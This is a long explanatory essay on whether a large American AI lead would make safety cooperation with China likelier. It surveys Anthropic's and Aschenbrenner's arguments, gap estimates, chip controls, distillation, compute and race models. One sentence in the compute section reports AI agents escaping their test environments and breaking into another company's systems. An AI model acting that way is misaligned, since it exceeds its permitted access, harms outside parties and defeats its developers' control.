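# Does a lead in AI make it easier to cooperate on safety with a rival?

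## What exactly is the claim, and who makes it?

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems, and their governments compete over them. Researchers in both countries worry that these systems might, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or escape their developers' control. ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that hopes for a worldwide approach to these risks depend on the two countries working together, and that each sees the other as the problem. Some American companies and analysts think cooperation will get easier once the United States is far ahead.

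The clearest published version of the claim comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In its policy paper *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic holds that the prospects for productive engagement with China on safety "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". The paper describes two futures. In one, Washington tightens its limits on chip sales, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the other, Washington does not tighten them, and Chinese labs trail by a few months.

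"Engagement" covers two different activities here. One is talk among experts, which Anthropic supports whenever possible. The other is dealings between governments. In the good scenario, the United States gains leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, as well as on trade and strategic competition. A lead could easily help with one kind of engagement and hurt the other.

### The terms, and why these two countries

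A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers need a great deal of computing power, or compute, to train one and more to run it for customers. This compute comes mainly from advanced chips. The best chips come from American companies and their suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so the US government can restrict access to them. Its export controls limit sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

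The sweeping controls date from October 2022. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policymakers' concern had shifted from misuse of advanced AI in general to China. They settled on helping American companies reach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the mental work people do) while slowing China down. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

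Chinese labs have ways around the controls. They use smuggled chips, and they rent chips in Southeast Asian data centres, because American export law covers the sale of a chip and not its use from a distance. They also practise distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another in order to copy its abilities cheaply. Anthropic accuses them of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts for the purpose. If Washington closed these routes, the company argues, the American lead would grow from the "several months or more" that Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports to the 12 to 24 months of the good scenario. (The months are the time the follower needs to match the leader's best models.)

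The rival is China because, in Anthropic's account, only China and the United States have well-funded, highly talented labs trying to build the most advanced AI. Anthropic wants a lead chiefly because it fears what the Chinese Communist Party would do with the best AI, at home through automated repression and abroad through its military. Easier safety talks are a side benefit, and most of the paper is about other things. A reader could accept the military case for a lead and still doubt that a lead makes cooperation easier, or the reverse.

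### Three things a lead might make easier

Anthropic's paper discusses engagement in two short paragraphs and gives no example of a lead producing it. The reasons to expect that a lead would do so are in other parts of the paper and in the work of earlier writers, and they support different conclusions.

The oldest version of the claim concerns the leader's own restraint. In 2023, when American opponents of AI rules repeatedly cited China, the newsletter Navigating AI Risks replied that the American lead already looked large enough to leave time for guardrails, even if those slowed innovation. A year later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and improve very quickly, and he wanted the United States to have a "healthy lead" of about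 two years when that happened. It could then "cash in" part of the lead, for instance by delaying six months at a critical moment or by moving much of its compute from making models stronger to making them reliable. He thought a two-month lead would leave no margin for such measures.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made much the same point to the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in February 2025. He said a country two years ahead might spend six months of that time making sure that what it builds is safe. He called this a best guess that might prove futile, and explained how this reasoning led to export controls. A country can stay ahead by running faster, which uses up the time it wanted for being careful, or by holding its rival back, which widens the gap without using up that time.

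A country that is L months ahead and spends p months on precautions ends up L − p months ahead, provided its rival keeps going at the same pace. With Amodei's numbers, a 24-month lead shrinks to 18 months after six months of precautions. At the bottom of Anthropic's range, a 12-month lead shrinks to six. With Aschenbrenner's two-month lead, the same six months put the leader four months behind. But the rival may not keep the same pace, since it can go on distilling the leader's existing models while the leader waits.

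How much lead a country needs also depends on how much safety measures cost. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds up the concrete demands of safety advocates and estimates that they would cost perhaps 1 or 2 percent, while America has a tenfold advantage in compute. If that is about right, a country needs almost no lead to adopt ordinary testing rules, and needs a large one only for something drastic like a six-month delay. Either way, in this version of the claim China does nothing, agrees to nothing, and need not even know about the measures. It is a stretch to call that cooperation, although a leader that never slows down for safety will probably have trouble persuading anyone else to.

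Giving safety practices away is different because someone on the other side has to want them. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said he hoped Anthropic's published work on looking inside models and supervising them would spread to China, and that he would be happy for DeepSeek, the Chinese lab then in the news for its R1 model, to copy it. A lead seems to have little to do with this, since a lab can publish a safety method whether it is ahead, level or behind.

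Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, though its lead also accelerates the whole field. In his example, recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. This pressure works among companies competing for the same engineers, but it presumably affects a lab in Hangzhou much less. Amodei had conceded something similar in 2025, when an interviewer asked how a race to be the most responsible could extend to China. He answered that one law can cover all Western companies but not both the United States and China.

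The version of the claim in which the leader shares safety methods also assumes that the leader can share a method without giving away the means to build a stronger model, that it is willing to do so, and that the follower has some use for the method. These assumptions don't matter if the leader only wants time for its own precautions.

Another version of the claim concerns bargaining, where both sides accept limits. Aschenbrenner thought a treaty fanciful while the race is tight, because either side could break out with a secret crash programme and gain a decisive advantage. He compared this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, when Washington and Moscow each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more would have gained little. He thought an AI treaty would be more like one that cut both sides to zero warheads, which would have been far less stable. He proposed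 that the United States wait until it is clear that it will win, then offer China a guarantee of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety norms and a ban on spreading the dangerous technology. In his account, the United States makes the offer to avoid a standoff or a last-ditch attack on its own AI projects, and China accepts because it has no better option.

Aschenbrenner also argues, in the same chapter, that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would mean complete military dominance, probably enough to knock out a rival's nuclear forces. If leaders in Beijing believed this, they would be accepting a promise of noninterference from a country that could break it at will. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and a reason to break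 it.

Anthropic's version is softer and lacks Aschenbrenner's moment of decision. The company expects a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line, so it's unclear when Beijing would conclude that it had lost and should negotiate. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, suggests gradual pressure instead. Democracies would form a coalition that shares chips among members and denies them to outsiders, and would make joining steadily more attractive and staying out steadily less so. Less like-minded countries could join once they were prepared to meet the coalition's standards. This would offer a follower something closer to admission on the leader's terms than to a treaty between equals.

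Amodei's view of what would bring China to negotiate has changed. In February 2025 he saw restraint as the purpose of the American lead, and cooperation as a separate and doubtful prospect. He thought treaties might make things 10 percent safer, and that only truly convincing evidence of a danger to every country at once could achieve much more. Fifteen months later Anthropic tied the prospects for cooperation to the size of the American lead. By the autumn of 2026 Amodei favoured pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists coordination with authoritarian governments as the third part of a plan for pacing, and the November sequel combines coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls".

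### The argument in steps

Put together from these sources, and with the missing premises filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. The United States can get 12 to 24 months ahead of China and stay there, mainly by cutting off chips and stopping distillation.
2. In a close race, companies release models without prudent testing and governments put off rules, because they fear falling behind.
3. A country that is far ahead has less to fear, so it can afford to slow down for safety.
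4. It does slow down.
5. It passes on what it learns about safety, and labs in the other country take it up.
6. The government that is behind concludes that it cannot catch up, and prefers agreed rules to a race it expects to lose.
7. The government that is ahead still wants rules that bind it too, and the other side believes it will keep to them.
8. So cooperation on safety is likelier with a large American lead than with a small one or none.

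Anthropic argues at length that the lead is attainable and more briefly that close races discourage caution. It gives no argument that a leader with time to spare would use it for safety, or that Beijing would believe American promises. At those points, the argument moves from what a leader could do to what two governments would do. The first four steps alone make a case for a lead as a margin of safety, and even someone who thinks China will never sign an agreement can accept them all.

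The conclusion is also only a comparison. Cooperation could be unlikely whatever the size of the lead and still be slightly more likely with a 24-month lead than with a 3-month one. Such a comparison normally holds everything else fixed, but nobody can do that here, because the United States would get its lead by denying China chips. Having a lead might help cooperation while the effort to get one harms it.

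### The opposing positions

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes that last objection in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if future agreements depend on checks built into the chips. He grants that the controls might still be worth it, but asks Anthropic to admit the harm to cooperation.

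Ding is also unconvinced that a large American lead produces safer outcomes. He cites a model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which extra competitors make outcomes worse when capability is low but can make them better when it is higher. That result is about the number of teams, so it bears only indirectly on the size of a lead. It is mainly a reason to doubt that less competition always means more care.

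One could also argue the opposite, that cooperation is most rational when the race is close, because neither side can then count on winning and each has something to give up in exchange for the other's restraint. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, focuses instead on verification, arguing that restraint is rational for a country only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too, and that shared warning signs with enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

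Others doubt that a leader has any reason to share, since it already has what it wants and anything it shows the follower may help the follower catch up. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic itself has, since September 2025, refused its models to users in China and to companies anywhere whose majority owners are based there. A company can refuse to sell a model and still publish a safety method, but one this wary will look hard at what it publishes. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), from the University of Technology Sydney, argues however that safety cooperation is in the United States' security interest and does not require trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing down. If so, the lead has little bearing on whether the two countries can cooperate.

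Another question is how China sees this. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and set off an arms race that neither wanted. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps create the dangerous world it describes. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage, and thinks Amodei has asserted more than he has shown. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

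Thorbecke also questions whether a lead over China would relieve the pressure to hurry. American companies cite China as the reason they can't stop, but since ChatGPT the strongest pressure on them seems to have come from each other. A company two years ahead of DeepSeek but only two weeks ahead of OpenAI still has reason to hurry. Amodei would presumably reply that domestic law can restrain all the American companies at once, and that fear of China is preventing such a law. But that fear may be exaggerated, since Beijing does not seem to put getting the best AI above all its other goals. A writer for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, notes that when Washington approved limited sales of H200 chips, Beijing discouraged its own labs from buying them, even though they were better than the domestic alternatives. It wanted to steer demand toward Chinese chipmakers.

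### Anthropic's interest in the answer

Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. Chip controls hold back competing labs, and action against distillation protects its models from cheap copies. It also asks the government to promote American AI abroad, where it sells. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, amid talk of a $30 trillion market. Other companies had already profited from rivalry with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the data company Palantir won up to $10 billion in contracts and Scale, another AI firm, won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department. Ding adds that many of the people best placed to criticise Anthropic's paper now work at the company or hope to.

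Some of the evidence points the other way. Anthropic loses sales by turning away Chinese-owned customers, and Amodei maintains that the company has repeatedly given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Having an interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to look harder at the premises Anthropic doesn't argue for. The most important of these is the one about a leader choosing to slow down, since Anthropic is among the companies that would have to do it. Amodei promises in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

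## How large is the lead, and how quickly could it be lost?

In late 2026, most estimates put the best American models six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months. In November, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Both estimates are well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. In July, though, some analysts thought the lead was down to a few weeks.

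### What the tests show

The longest record of the lead comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, released by the Beijing company Moonshot AI in November 2025, scored about 145. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score seven months earlier.

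Scores like these are approximate. The error range on Kimi K2 Thinking's score is about four points wide. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the error range alone equals three or four months of progress.

In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine had questions that their makers do not release publicly, which matters because a lab can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident.

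Two months later Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It trailed only those models in the broader rankings of another evaluator, Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap no longer held, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

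When British and American government testers then tried Kimi K3 on hacking, the results were very different (UK AISI and CAISI, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their choosing on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

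Other estimates are given as percentages. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. These figures don't form a single trend, since Stanford's number for March is lower than Bloomberg's for May. They also can't be converted into months, because when two models both answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores will be close even if one model is much better. China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper and CAISI is an American government agency, and each has published an estimate that its own government might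 like.

The newest reporting suggests the gap may be growing again. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

### Why the answers differ

Part of the disagreement about the lead is over how to measure it. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which anyone can calculate from test scores and release dates. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which has to be forecast. A government would want to know the forward-looking gap before slowing down. The two gaps can differ a lot if the follower has just lost access to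 chips.

Even the backward-looking gap depends on how evenly the frontier moves. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change) have been four months behind the best closed ones, or 8 points on its index. But at 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. Both figures can be right if the leading models had just made a jump. This comes close to a comparison of countries, because a Chinese model was probably the best open-weight model for part of that time. CAISI (2026) described GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.AI, as the best open-weight model, while noting that it lagged behind the American frontier.

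Release dates also leave out models that a lab hasn't released. The forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts the gap at about two months by release date, since Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Moonshot matched it with Kimi K2.6 in April. But Anthropic already had the much stronger Mythos in February, and counting it widens the gap to about six months. An unreleased model gives the leader room for caution, but it probably does less than a released one to persuade a follower that catching up is impossible, because the follower can't test it.

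The American lead is largest in compute. Wang says the United States has about seven times as much as China. Anthropic cites an estimate that it will have roughly 11 times as much if Washington tightens its restrictions, and a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates that a tenfold compute advantage translates into a lead of one to two years. The lead on the tests is perhaps half that. If his estimate is about right, Chinese labs are making up the difference in some other way.

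The United States may not be ahead on adoption. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to these cheaper models.

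Bauschard argues that a lead matters only where it changes what one side can do to the other. That seems right for military purposes, and it makes the hacking tests more informative than the coding rankings. For cooperation on safety, the relevant lead is how long a country can hold back before its rival catches up, and the forward-looking gap in models is the closest measure of that.

### How a lead shrinks

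tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the abilities of Chinese models into two parts. One part is homegrown, from China's own chips, researchers and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers, and the use of American models as research assistants. If the homegrown part is large, China keeps advancing when American labs stop. If it is small, China slows down with them.

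**Distillation.** Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) has the broadest evidence that Chinese developers copy American models. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that developers were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. The House committee goes further, saying that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.

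What happens when copying gets harder is better evidence of how much it contributes than how common it is. Z.AI meant to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and didn't. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who said better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. This is one anonymous source on one model, and "partly" could mean a little or a lot.

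The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the hacking results. The public versions of the American models have safeguards meant to refuse hacking requests, so a lab that learns from their answers would find few good examples of hacking to copy. But a lab that simply put its effort into coding would get the same pattern of results.

Jeffrey Ding doubts that distillation deserves so much weight. In ChinAI he lists the dependence of Chinese labs on it among Anthropic's unfounded assumptions, and refers readers to Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects. Ding says Lambert's piece shows how Anthropic's broad language about distillation could hurt AI development within the United States. He adds that Anthropic, which recently paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, may not be the right company to complain.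 These are good reasons to be careful about the remedy and about who is asking for it, but they don't show that distillation contributes little. The size of its contribution remains the biggest unknown in the estimate, and tilmanr and Schaeffer, who want American labs to slow down, call its influence only "plausibly significant".

The evidence that smuggled and rented chips matter is somewhat firmer. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate.

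Renting computing power overseas has been just as useful to Chinese labs. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, but people familiar with its plans told reporters that it expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses that access entirely. Z.AI had hoped to finish its delayed model by the end of the year, but the model could slip into 2027 for the same reason. If these forecasts are right, the American lead will grow in 2027 even if American labs do nothing new. The forecasts could be wrong, though, and Chinese labs have found ways around earlier controls.

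When an American lab publishes a model or a method, everyone can use it. The most visible recent case is gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the same month as its closed model GPT-5. In Epoch's data, gpt-oss-120b scored about 140 and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference of about nine months at the usual rate of progress. The Chinese company Alibaba had released an open model scoring 145 a month earlier, so OpenAI's open release did little to close the gap. The effect of published research methods is harder to track because methods don't receive scores. Alexander thinks that most advances in either country quickly reach the other, by diffusion or by theft.

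**Theft** of a frontier model's parameters could remove most of a lead overnight, while the other routes reduce it over months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the parameters, and notes that the leading labs are not on course to withstand a determined state. This evidence concerns how exposed the labs are, so nobody can say how many months of lead a theft would remove. A thief would also still need compute to run the stolen model for many users.

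Chinese labs clearly do original work. Z.AI's GLM-5.4, released in late November, has 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three leading labs, while China has dozens of strong ones that take turns leading, so trouble at one doesn't hold back the rest.

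Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about one-sixteenth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out three months earlier and scored only five points higher. Epoch labels the GPT-5 compute figure speculative. Alexander maintains that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones and that most claims otherwise miscount chips. Anthropic argues that finding better methods also takes compute, because labs have to run experiments. Epoch's figures can't settle whether Chinese labs have better methods, because they would look the same whether a lab saved compute through its own new ideas or by training on a rival model's answers.

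### Nine times the compute

Parrack thinks the American lead in compute matters much more than the few months' lead in research, so the focus on months is a mistake. Parrack says the United States has about nine times China's compute, a lead of several years, and concludes that it can pace its research while it continues to deploy AI.

More compute speeds up AI research partly because AI systems now do some of the work. A lab with more chips can run more of these AI researchers and more experiments at once. Research speed rises less than proportionally with compute, since experiments often can't start until others finish. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American lab could then use part of its compute to match its rival's speed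 and the rest for safety and security.

Compute also determines how much AI a country can use. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China puts half a unit into research and an American lab matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left for everything else, including defence, and China has 0.5, which is Parrack's ratio of 17 to 1.

Parrack adds that pacing may not slow development at all. In 2026 OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and its AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A steadier pace might have prevented some of these problems.

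Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies keep theirs separate. Parrack's figures partly weaken this objection. Even if China put half its compute into research, each leading American lab could match that with a small fraction of its own. But those labs also serve paying customers, and would have to turn some of them away to free the chips.

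A more serious objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is holding back. The argument is weak here, because the controls are a large part of why the United States has a nine-to-one advantage in compute. Alexander reports an estimate that allowing sales of advanced chips to China would cut that advantage to about two to one. A country that slowed down because of its compute lead would need to watch that lead closely and be ready to speed up if it shrank.

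Parrack also considers what happens if the United States misjudges the gap and China pulls ahead. With more compute, an American lab should be able to catch up, and even at parity the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. But the figure of 1.9 assumes equally capable models. If better AI does better research, a lab with a weaker model would lose part of the speed it was relying on to catch up.

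The record since 2023 is another reason for caution, because the advantage Parrack describes has not yet shown up as a growing lead. If American labs did research 1.9 times as fast, and nothing else affected the gap, their lead would grow by almost a month every month. By Epoch's measure, it averaged seven months over three years and was about that size at the end. Copying and rented chips may have offset the gains from compute. Or compute may only now be starting to speed up research, as AI takes over more of the work, which is closer to what Parrack expects.

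### What precautions cost

In November 2025, Alexander estimated that safety rules would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training an AI model. The estimate covers measures then under discussion in California, New York and Washington, which would require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results. Alexander put the cost of testing at $25 million, at most a tenth of a percent of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI labs thought that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1 percent. Outside audits and chips that report their location might add another 1 percent. At 2 percent, a tenfold compute advantage would shrink to about 9.8-fold.

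If a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of 12 to 24 months, and equal multiples of compute are worth equal amounts of time, then a drop from a 10-fold to a 9.8-fold advantage shortens the lead by three to six days. A drop from 10-fold to 2-fold through chip sales would leave a lead of only about four to seven months.

A pause shortens a lead more than testing rules do. Suppose the United States is six months, or 26 weeks, ahead, and all its leading labs stop developing stronger models for six weeks. If China continues at full speed, the lead falls to 20 weeks, a reduction of 23 percent. Anthropic alone announced a training delay of that length in November 2026. When only one company pauses, the country loses less of its lead because the company's competitors carry on.

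But the follower may not keep its usual speed. If the leader pauses for p weeks and the follower moves at s times its usual speed during that time, a lead of L weeks shrinks to L − s × p. The table gives the share of the lead that a six-week pause would use up.

| Lead before the pause | Follower at half speed | Follower at usual speed | Follower at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 35% | 69% | all of it, and more |
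| 6 months | 12% | 23% | 46% |
| 9 months | 8% | 15% | 31% |
| 12 months | 6% | 12% | 23% |
| 24 months | 3% | 6% | 12% |

The half-speed column applies to a follower that depends on copying, but perhaps only once it starts to run out of things to learn from the leader's existing models. A follower that could only copy would eventually match the best released model and stop there. The leader could then lose its whole lead during a long pause, but it would not fall behind. If the leader also makes copying harder during the pause, as American companies have been doing, the follower slows down sooner.

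AI that speeds up research could move the follower into the double-speed column, and it could help the leader even more. With Parrack's figure of 1.9, an American lab that resumes work after a six-week pause gains 0.9 weeks on its rival every week, and recovers the lost ground in just under seven weeks. Faster research also means that each month of lead contains more progress. If research runs at three times today's pace, a six-month lead equals 18 months of progress at the present rate, so a leader has more to lose by misjudging its lead.

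It is unclear how soon AI research could start to accelerate by itself. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, an interview by Lambert (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI was most struck by OpenAI's finding that its researchers' spending on the company's coding tool, Codex, was doubling every month. He took this as a sign that the researchers get a lot of value from AI, but not as strong evidence that research would start to accelerate by itself within six months.

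### What "fragile" means

Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile" in an interview for *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). Bauschard reports that Amodei argues democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. A six-month lead would then allow a few weeks of extra testing before an important release, or one six-week pause. Four such pauses in quick succession would use up 24 of the 26 weeks, unless the leader regained ground in between.

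The leader also has to decide how much to hold back without knowing which estimate is right. If the true lead is two months rather than the usual estimate of six, a pause that seemed to use up a quarter of the lead would use up more than two-thirds of it. A careful government would plan on one of the lower figures and hold back less than the six-month estimate seems to allow.

Negotiating takes far longer than testing. Arms treaties usually take years, so a government that opened talks with a six-month lead could not count on still having it at signing.

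## What do models and experiments say about safety when one side is ahead?

A real rival watches the leader and decides how careful to be in response. Subtracting months of precautions from months of lead ignores this, because it assumes the follower's speed is fixed. Game theorists model such situations mathematically and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

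Race models can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do. The premise to test here is that a country far ahead can slow down for safety without losing its lead. Most race models cover how careful each side is, and few include anything like an agreement, so we can learn more from them about the leader's own restraint than about treaties.

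### How much safety a lead buys

Much of the later work starts from a short paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each team in their model has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

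A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much less the team values a rival's success than its own. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Now take two sides that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can win only by making up the distance Δ through carelessness, which means choosing a safety level just under s − Δ. If it does this, its expected payoff is about s − Δ. If it holds back and lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). So it overtakes only if

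s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/e without provoking the follower. It has no reason to choose less, since that would only add risk to a race it is winning anyway. Safety can't go above 1, so the leader chooses min(1, Δ/e), which matches the paper's formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which still leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The follower could win by dropping its own safety to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2, but it gets the same payoff (0.4 × 0.5) if the leader wins, so it gains nothing by winning. If the leader tried for a safety of 0.6, the follower could win with a safety of 0.4, and it would prefer that payoff of 0.4 to the 0.3 it gets by losing. The table gives the leader's safety for other values.

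| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. But if enmity also doubles, from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. A lead gained in ways that raise enmity in the same proportion therefore does not increase the leader's safety, and it makes the follower more careless. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) gives the follower's safety as (1 − e) × Δ/e, which is 0.2 in the original example and zero once both the lead and enmity have doubled.

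Nobody has measured the enmity between the United States and China, so it's hard to say whether chip controls raise it as fast as they raise the American lead. If that lead grew from 6–9 months to 12–24 months, it would be 1.3 to 4 times as long. Enmity in this model can't go above 1, since Armstrong and colleagues set aside teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster. If enmity is now 0.5, it can at most double, so quadrupling the lead would still increase safety, but lengthening it by a third could easily reduce safety.

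A lead of 1 in the model equals all the ground a team would lose by going from no precautions to total safety. If total safety would delay a developer by 12 months, a six-month lead is 0.5. At an enmity of 1, the leader can spend exactly its six-month lead on precautions, as simple subtraction suggests. At an enmity of 0.5, it can spend all 12 months, because the follower also fears a disaster and spends six months on precautions of its own. Subtraction is therefore the pessimistic case, where the follower gains nothing by holding back. If total safety were as small a burden as the testing rules whose cost Scott Alexander put at 1 or 2 percent, almost any lead would be enough. The burden is presumably much larger, but nobody knows how large.

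A leader can also get more safety out of the same lead by lowering enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies firms that promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If each firm promises half of its winnings to causes that all the firms value as highly as their own success, enmity falls by half. A lead of 0.2 then gives a safety of 0.8 instead of 0.4, the same gain as doubling the lead. Aschenbrenner's proposal that America share the peaceful benefits of AI would work in a similar way if China believed the promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a windfall might be powerful enough to break its promise, and it would be even harder to hold a country to one.

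In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding quotes a result from *Racing to the Precipice* about the number of teams. That result comes from a case where each team knows only its own capability. In that case, no team knows whether it is ahead, so the size of the lead can't influence what any team does.

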